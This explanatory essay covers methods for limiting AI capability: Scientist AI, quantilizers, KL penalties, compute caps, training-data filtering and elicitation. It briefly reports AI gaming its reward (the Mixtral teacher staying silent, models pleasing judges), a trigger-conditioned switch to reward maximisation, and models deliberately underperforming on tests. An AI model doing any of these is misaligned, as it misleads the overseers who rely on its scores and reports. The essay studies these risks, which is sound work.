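In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose restricting the system's goals more directly. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use these theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system could help with research. It could also estimate the probability that another AI system's action will cause harm, and software could block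 the action if that probability is too high.

A system without goals of its own would avoid some dangers, such as secretly working against its owners. But its owners could still use its answers to act. Someone could ask which step is most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate this loop. Together, the program and the Scientist AI would pursue a goal with superhuman ability, even though the Scientist AI only answered questions.

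## Whether a system trained on human work can exceed human ability

AlphaZero trained without any human games, so it was not limited to the human level. Language models begin by learning to predict text that people wrote, which might seem to limit them to human ability. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to believe that a model trained purely to imitate people would generalise beyond their level of ability. That is a drawback for researchers who want more capable systems, but a vendor could present it as a safety feature.

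However, a language model is trained on text from millions of people, who know different things and make different mistakes, so it does not imitate just one person.

### A model that beats all its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model can outperform every expert who produced its training data. In their setup, several experts answer the same kinds of question, and each training example comes from one of them, chosen at random. The model has unlimited data and fits it perfectly, so the probability it gives each answer is the average of the experts' probabilities.

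Suppose the experts are two chess players, and each tends towards a different blunder in a certain position:

| | Good move | Blunder A | Blunder B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Model at temperature 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Model at temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, the software draws moves according to the model's own probabilities, so the model finds the good move 40% of the time, as often as each player does. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setup, the model's expected score at this temperature is always the average of the experts' expected scores, so it can't be higher than the best expert's.

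At a temperature of zero, the software always plays the most likely move, which is the good one because the players share good moves but make different blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always picking its most likely answer would also beat that expert. In this setup, imitation therefore prevents the model from beating the best expert only while the temperature is high enough, and whoever runs the software can usually lower it.

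### Five judges who are right 70% of the time

Picking the most likely answer amounts to a vote among the experts. To see how much voting can improve accuracy, suppose five judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three judges are.

| Judges who are right | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Three | 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9% |
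| Four | 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0% |
| Five | 0.7⁵ = 16.8% |
| At least three | 83.7% |

If five judges independently choose between two options and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 25 such judges, it is right about 98% of the time. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, by which the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: the judges are equally competent, more often right than wrong, and independent, and each picks one of exactly two options. If each judge were right only 30% of the time, the majority of five would be right 16% of the time.

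Shared errors reduce or remove the gain from majority voting. If all five judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, like each of them. Now suppose a fifth of the questions contain a misleading clue that fools every judge, and each judge gets 87.5% of the other questions right. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority is right on about 98% of the questions without the clue and wrong on all the others, so it is right 79% of the time overall. Adding more such judges can never raise this above 80%.

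*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent voters whose share of correct votes would vary as much as that of a group with correlated errors. For *n* voters with a correlation of γ, the number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ). At a correlation of 0.1, five voters are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under ten.

Language models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Part of this gap may come from weaker models outvoting the best one. When models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors coincide more often among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

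Taking a majority vote can still improve accuracy when the methods being combined share some of their errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three methods of prompting the same model to classify speakers at council meetings. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to that method, and a majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single method.

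### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained three small transformers to continue the written record of a game. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish.

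At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. The first model had clearly surpassed the players it learned from, since a 450-point lead means scoring about 93% against the weaker player under the usual rating formula. At a temperature of 1, neither model surpassed the players in its training data.

The likely explanation is that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players make different blunders. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature of the first model, its estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. The gains came mostly from large improvements in a few positions, as one would expect if the model was avoiding blunders.

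The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. They also found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated group, which supports their explanation. However, they could measure variety only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

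None of the models was superhuman, and even the successful ones were rated slightly below Stockfish's level 1, at 1552. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. A model trained on the world's best players could improve on them by removing errors only where their mistakes differ.

### Combining what different people know

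A group of experts can know far more than any member. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained language models on the experts' statements. They tested three ways to surpass every expert:

- **Cancelling errors.** Each expert had only 20% of the facts right and made random errors about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. Most experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer was usually the most common.
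- **Combining specialities.** Each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. The errors need not be independent here, but experts must write more about what they know than about what they don't.
- **Connecting facts.** One expert might know who runs a company, and another where that person was born. No expert could say where the company's head was born. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and over 60% when it wrote down the intermediate step.

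These were simulations, and real experts behave less neatly than simulated ones. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

A model with broad knowledge can outscore every human on a test of many subjects, even if the best human in each subject outscores it there. Suppose a test covers 100 subjects, and each specialist scores 90% in one subject and 30% in the others. Each specialist's overall score is then about 31%. A model that scores 80% in every subject does worse than the specialist in each one, but its overall score is 80%. A vendor could truthfully say that this model is worse than the leading human expert in every subject, but that would do little to reassure someone worried about what one system can do.

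### Speed, selection and rewards

Human text also doesn't limit a model to human speed, because it rarely records how long people took to write it. Suppose a system reviews contracts as well as a good lawyer, but takes a minute per contract instead of an hour. Its owner could run 1,000 copies and review 60,000 contracts an hour.

Another route is to make many attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The system needs some way to recognise a successful attempt, such as using the Lean kernel to check a proof.

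Without a checker, the system can take the most common answer. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), this raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, though the gain shrinks as models improve. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that with enough samples from one model, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. If the model gives the right answer to a question 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, voting will almost always choose a wrong answer. On the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a reliable checker could raise accuracy well above that of both the vote and the best model.

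Reward training can turn such occasional successes into regular ones by making attempts that pass a program's checks more likely. As in AlphaZero's training, the reward doesn't depend on how well people do the task, so improvement doesn't have to stop at the human level. Human text gives the model the starting point it needs, because training has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Where software can't check the result, as with an essay, the reward usually comes from human judgement or an imitation of it, and the model may learn to please the judge rather than do the task better.

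Given these methods, a vendor can't infer from human training data that a system will be limited to human ability. The vendor would need a further restriction to keep the system close to what people do. The methods don't prove that any particular model will become superhuman.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a restriction in a paper for a 2016 workshop. An ordinary optimiser picks the action with the highest expected utility, a score for how well the action serves the optimiser's goal. If the designers left something out of that score, the best-scoring action may be disastrous. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

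A quantilizer works differently:

1. Start from a baseline, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one.
2. Rank these actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the top fraction *q* of the baseline's probability.
4. Pick at random from that fraction, in proportion to the baseline's weights.

To derive the bound on harm, let γ(*a*) be the probability that the person takes action *a*, and let *c*(*a*) be its cost, which is zero or more. The quantilizer takes each action within the top fraction with a probability of γ(*a*)/*q*, and never takes the others. So no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, and

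expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected cost of the baseline

Suppose *q* is 0.01 and one human action in a million is harmful. The quantilizer's risk is then at most 100 in a million. It reaches this maximum only if all the harmful actions rank in the top 1%, and its risk is zero if none of them do. The method's main attraction is that the designers don't need to know which actions are harmful.

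The quantilizer can exceed human ability despite the bound. Suppose the baseline is the world's best bridge designer, and the utility score measures quality well. With *q* at 0.01, every design would rank in the top 1% of the designer's work, which no human could match consistently.

Drawing 100 actions from the baseline and taking the best one has the same bound. A harmful action can be chosen only if it is among the 100, and the probability of that is at most 100 in a million. Picking the best of many attempts can therefore raise a system's ability above the human level while limiting its harm.

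The protection weakens when the system makes many choices. If each independent choice carries a one in 10,000 risk of harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 10% over 1,000 choices and 63% over 10,000. For a person with the baseline risk, the chance would be only 1% after 10,000 choices.

A quantilizer's bound on risk is weaker when harm takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, and a person would take each with an independent probability of 1%. The person would cause the disaster one time in a million. If each step makes up the top 1% of available actions, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 takes all three with certainty. The bound for three successive choices is 100³, or a million, times the human risk. That equals a probability of 1, so the bound gives no protection.

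The designers could instead apply the quantilizer once to whole plans. This keeps the factor at 100, but the system can't do much better than a person who gets 100 tries at the whole plan. MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that their safety depends strongly on the choice of baseline.

### Penalties for departing from human behaviour

In practice, the baseline usually has to be a model that imitates people. Developers also use such a model as the base model in reward training. They often penalise the trained model for departing from it, hoping the trained model will improve without behaving strangely. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why this penalty may fail to restrain a capable system.

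The usual penalty is the KL divergence. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely an output is under the trained model than under the base model, averaged over the trained model's outputs. If the base model shows some behaviour once in 22,000 conversations, training it to show that behaviour every time gives a penalty of about 10, the natural logarithm of 22,000.

A good imitator must allow for behaviour that is absent from its data. Suppose it has years of data on how a company's staff behave. One explanation of the data is "act like the staff". Another is "act like the staff until a message in Welsh arrives, then do whatever maximises the reward". If no such message has arrived, both explanations fit equally well. The imitator gives more weight to shorter explanations, so it assigns the second a lower probability, but it can't rule it out.

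If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second explanation keeps at least 1/2²⁰, or about a millionth, of the weight of the first. When a message in Welsh arrives, the trained system can switch to maximising reward, which the staff might never do, for a total penalty of about 14 nats. It incurs this penalty essentially once, however long it then continues.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation. If an event has never happened before, and both the event and the goal have short descriptions, then some policy earns nearly the maximum reward after the event while keeping a small KL divergence from the imitator. More training data helps very little, because it takes an extremely long time to run out of simple events that have never happened.

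Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. The trained system played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was higher when the student's replies sounded positive. It had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5, so the system could collect many such scores within the length limit. With a budget of 10, it behaved the same way, but less strongly.

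Real teachers would almost never respond with repeated silence to a student who says "I didn't want to bother you", and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations goes that way. The penalty therefore probably underestimated how far the system had moved from human behaviour. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model's to those from the version with a budget of 20 in 88.7% of cases.

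The experiment is good evidence for the central mechanism, that reward training can amplify a simple behaviour to which the imitator assigns a low but nonzero probability, although silence is not a catastrophe and no real model is the ideal imitator in the theorem. A quantilizer has the same weakness if its baseline is a learned imitation, because the factor 1/*q* then multiplies the imitation's harm rate, which may be much higher than the human rate.

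Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation gives it, and asks a person for help when the explanations disagree too much. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, an action people would never take gets zero probability. Nobody yet knows how to build this efficiently. Cohen and colleagues expect "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" from it if it works, so they don't offer it as a way to keep a system at human level.

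### Systems that reason like people

The AI company Conjecture proposed restricting how a system reasons as well as what it does. Its goal in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) was to build "predictably boundable systems". A later page with the same title describes building a system from components that each do a specific, predictable task, with sparing use of language models. According to the explainer *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, a successful system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

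This could make a system easier to check, because engineers could follow its reasoning and test each component. But the 2023 proposal deliberately left out most technical details and offered no proof that the whole system would stay within human limits.

It is also hard to show that a system reasons like a person. *Chessformer* (2026) describes chess programs such as Maia, whose developers trained separate networks to imitate players in different rating ranges. Such a program can choose the same move as a person through a different process, so comparing moves can't show whether it reasons like a person. Conjecture's approach would need evidence about the system's internal steps.

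Even if a system were perfectly limited to human-level reasoning, it could still exceed human ability in speed and breadth. If it reasoned exactly like a good engineer but worked 1,000 times faster, it could do nearly three years of the engineer's work in a day.

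## Capping compute, training data or test scores

Training on human work does not keep a system at human level, so some developers and governments try to limit something they can measure. They can cap the computing used in training, remove subjects from the training text, or refuse to release a model that scores too high on tests. These caps are meant to limit ability and don't make a model more truthful. A model with less knowledge may guess more often, as the smaller gpt-oss model did on SimpleQA.

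### Training compute and the EU threshold

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that a developer's computers perform to set a model's weights. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. (FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or data centre works, which is a different quantity.) A common approximation for language models is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

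A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers may exceed the best-known compute threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act, but doing so can bring extra legal duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than this. The threshold is used to classify models as having "systemic risk". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models in this category must notify the Commission and take steps to make the models safe and secure. They may still train and sell them. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this category if it finds equivalent capabilities. A vendor whose model is below 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have fewer legal duties, but a buyer can infer little from this about what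 the model can do.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months. The law requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Regulators also rely on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has an independent technical way to check them.

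Some researchers propose hard caps on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which give figures. One would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷, so the highest caps are a thousand times the lowest.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, along with a limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. Its drafters would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they use compute because they can measure it. They set the cap slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the cap.

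### How better algorithms erode a cap

A compute cap limits the number of operations in a training run, but better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same number. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, then after three years a training run at the cap achieves what would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. If they cut it to a sixth each year, the factor is 216. Faster chips don't weaken the cap in this way, because they only perform the permitted operations sooner and more cheaply.

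The table applies several rates to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column gives the time until a run at the cap matches a 10²⁷ FLOP run that uses today's algorithms.

| Gain per year | Gain after three years | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP matches 10²⁷ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.09× | 1.3× | about 80 |
| 1.8× | 5.8× | about 12 |
| 3× | 27× | 6.3 |
| 6× | 216× | 3.9 |

Published estimates cover this whole range, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several. A study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to gains of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. The estimate for image classification is similar, at 9 months, but even less certain.

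The rate of 1.09 comes from experiments in which researchers retrained older designs with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain over the same period, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. The remaining changes contributed only a factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows how much this matters for small models. It compares an estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with the gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which could be as little as 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year. A cap might therefore lose its effect more slowly than the headline rates imply, because developers could no longer increase scale to benefit from new methods. However, 10²⁴ FLOP is 100 million times 10¹⁶, so new methods may still bring large gains at that level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*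 (2025), which looks for newer models that match older ones with less compute, had too little data to determine how the gains depend on scale.

Algorithmic progress has also been very uneven. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gain at 2023 compute levels, on a logarithmic scale. A cap could therefore work well for years and then lose much of its effect when someone invents a better architecture.

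### Less training compute, better performance

Developers can also build a better model with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably did this with GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. A cap set just below GPT-4.5's training compute would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but probably allowed GPT-5.

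Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI putting more of its effort into post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New ways of training models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same result. The saving is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

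This comparison covers only the final training run. Counting experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Anyone who writes a cap has to decide whether to count experiments. They also have to decide how to treat a small model trained on text that a large model generated, because the small model benefits from compute that its own training run did not use.

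Epoch AI did not expect training compute to keep falling. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total.

### What a low cap can still do

Improving algorithms weaken a compute cap over time, but a cap that starts low enough can still delay superhuman systems. Suppose a generally superhuman system would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's algorithms, though nobody knows the real figure. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be too low by a factor of 10,000. Algorithms would close that gap in about 8.4 years if their efficiency improved threefold each year, or 5.1 years if it improved sixfold. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, they would close the gap in only 2.1 or 1.3 years, respectively.

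The proposed agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, which would slow the erosion of its compute limits. Its overseers would monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP and could adjust the limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports thresholds but also says that new architectures and training methods would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. It recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly.

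But a lower cap is harder to enforce. To cancel out a threefold gain each year, regulators would have to reduce a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, so they could reach the lowered cap in less than four weeks. Inspectors would find 16 chips in an office much harder to spot than a data centre with 100,000.

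Compute caps are also a poor way to prevent narrow superhuman ability. Stockfish plays superhuman chess on a laptop. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a contest in abstract reasoning, describes competitive results from networks with 7 million weights, about a thousandth as many as a small language model has.

### Predicting abilities from smaller models

To choose a compute cap, regulators need to know what a model trained with that much compute could do. Developers can predict fairly well how much a model's text prediction will improve with more compute, but *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a dispute over whether they can predict its abilities. In 2022, Ganguli et al. and Wei et al. reported that the abilities of small models did not show what large ones would be able to do. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that on some benchmarks, only models trained with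 large amounts of compute score above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps result from the way testers measure performance. Suppose a ten-token answer counts only if every token is right, and errors are independent. If the accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. A tester who marks only whole answers sees almost no progress and then a sudden leap, even though accuracy per token improved steadily.

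This convincingly explains some jumps, but it does not make abilities predictable in general. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that better metrics reduce the irregularity without removing it, and cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) explains that if the relationship between scale and performance changes at some point, results from smaller models can't show what happens beyond it. Someone worried about a model writing malware cares whether the whole program works, so a jump in complete answers matters even if a finer measure would have predicted it.

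Forecasters can also use simpler tasks on which small models' results correlate with later success at harder ones, as *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models with the same perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, have the same capabilities. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about a model by testing another that predicts text equally well, but this doesn't help with a model that predicts text better than any existing one.

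This favours caps below the level of models that people have already built and tested. Regulators who set a cap above that level have to rely on a forecast.

### Removing specialist text before training

A developer can also try to keep a model ignorant of a subject by removing text about it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons, using harmless stand-ins such as questions about virology and laboratory techniques. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and each on 550 billion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per model.

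Their filter worked as follows:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and the researchers made these into a blocklist.
2. Software searched all the training documents for these terms, and flagged those that contained at least two. In the main part of the training data, this was 8.4% of the documents.
3. In the strict version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In a weaker version, they did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion they used a second program to judge the flagged documents and kept those it considered harmless.

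The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the biological questions, they scored close to chance when they had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models what they had missed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models whose knowledge had been removed after training. One removal method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of a forbidden subject. It soon stopped working even when the further training used only ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not teach the filtered models the missing material. Removal after training probably fails sooner because it mostly hides knowledge that is still in the weights.

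Resistance to 300 million tokens of further training is still a modest obstacle. That training took about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker who can do that can easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable training text may be harder to obtain. The creators of the documents and test questions used here reported spending over $200,000.

O'Brien and colleagues asked the filtered models 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the summary. A search tool can also supply facts missing from the training data. So a developer who filters the data well can say the model did not learn certain facts, but can't promise that a system built on it will be unable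 to use them.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because only a few documents contain them, and that it works less well for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. By the same logic, the ability to reason or plan would be hard to filter out, because a model can learn it from almost any text.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents from the training data discards a lot of harmless text and can still leave relevant passages in other documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep the models good at biology.

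In the largest models, which had 1.8 billion weights, the filter hurt performance on medical text as much as cutting training compute by a factor of more than 7,000. Removing whole documents hurt it as much as a cut by a factor of about 30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to medicine.

The filtered models still answered medical questions. Some answers were coherent but false, such as one that listed cancer among the conditions that dry lips can indicate. Limiting a model's knowledge can therefore cause hallucinations unless the developer also teaches it to decline. Rathi and Radford were able to teach this to the models with the medical tokens removed. After training to refuse medical questions, these models refused new ones about twice as often as the unfiltered model and showed no notable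 increase in refusals of other questions. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a few examples in the prompt.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. At regular intervals during pre-training, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about 1 billion weights, the results were:

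| Method | Medical tokens needed |
| --- | --- |
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then removing knowledge after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pre-training | 2.09 million |

Suppression increased the amount about twentyfold, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on. These numbers are not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their much smaller models predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well theirs answered questions.

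### One model, two scores on the same day

A developer could also promise not to release any model that scores above a certain level on a test. But the score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, extra training and computing time used to bring out the model's abilities. Better elicitation can raise the score without any change to the weights, so the score is only a lower bound on how well the model can do on that test.

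GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how large the difference can be. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the test, used two harnesses, programs that connect the model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

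ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different settings of how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize published both of the best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day. If OpenAI had promised to withhold any model that scored above 70%, it could have released Astra based on the score with one harness but not the other. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, so higher spending does not explain the higher score.

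ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, which is sensible for a ranking. For a cap, the relevant figure is the highest score a user could get. Comparing one kind of score with the other can be very misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

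Even a score of 99.9% does not show that Astra is superhuman. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize took that median from tests with about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles, so Astra was not compared with the best players. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

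### How much elicitation can add

Other published gains from elicitation vary a great deal:

- **Memory.** In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its history had this effect. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six with these settings.
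- **Computing time.** With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. The relationship is not simple, because the model did better with no reasoning than with a little.
- **Prompting.** MAI-DxO's prompts added about 7 percentage points to o3's diagnostic accuracy.
- **Repeated attempts.** *ARC Prize 2025* calls the refinement loop the defining theme of that year's contest. In such a loop, software tests a proposed solution, feeds the result back and asks for a better one. Contestants built some of these loops around existing commercial models.
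- **Tools.** In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For one maze game, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Further training can reveal even more ability. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the model that had knowledge removed after training did worse on medical questions than the one that had it suppressed during pre-training, yet it needed only about a fourteenth as much medical text as the other to catch up with the unfiltered model. A model may also deliberately underperform when it detects a test.

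High scores can mislead too, because a model may do well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. O'Brien and colleagues started from a set of four-option biology questions on which always picking the longest option gave the right answer 46% of the time. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

A developer can leave a safety margin below the cap. If users might triple a model's score after release, a limit of 60% means withholding any model that scores above 20% in the developer's own tests. But the developer can't prove that a factor of three is enough. More testing may reveal a higher score without ever establishing the maximum, and Rice's theorem rules out a checker that could determine the maximum for every program. A developer that hosts the model can at least keep testing it and restrict access when someone finds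 a better way to raise its score.

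## How to assess a vendor's claim

Developers cannot prove that their tests have found a model's highest possible score, and buyers usually know even less about the model. They can still find out how much of a claim the vendor can support by asking seven questions in order:

1. What does the vendor promise will never happen? "Hallucination" could mean an invented reference, a false statement or a claim that the source does not support. The definition should be clear enough that two people who apply it to the same output will usually agree.
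2. For which inputs? The promise may cover everything a user can type, or only questions like the ones the vendor tested.
3. What prevents it? Software that blocks an output, as Jev's does with answers outside the developer's list, can support the word "never". Training and instructions only make an output less likely.
4. What is the evidence? The buyer needs to know how many outputs the vendor tested, how it chose them and how many were wrong.
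5. Who checked the outputs? Outside testers who choose their own questions have less reason to overlook errors than the vendor's staff.
6. Which changes would end the promise? Possible examples are a new version of the model, a new system prompt, different documents, or users who write in another language.
7. What does the vendor owe the customer if the promise fails?

The order saves work. Nobody can test for an event that the vendor can't define. If software is supposed to block the event completely, the buyer should have someone examine that software, because a sample of outputs can't show that the event will never happen.

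### What a test without errors shows

Most vendors will answer the fourth question with a test result. If a tester checks *n* random outputs from real use and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*, provided errors are independent and *n* is not very small. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 1 in 20 such tests would find no errors. If the tester finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

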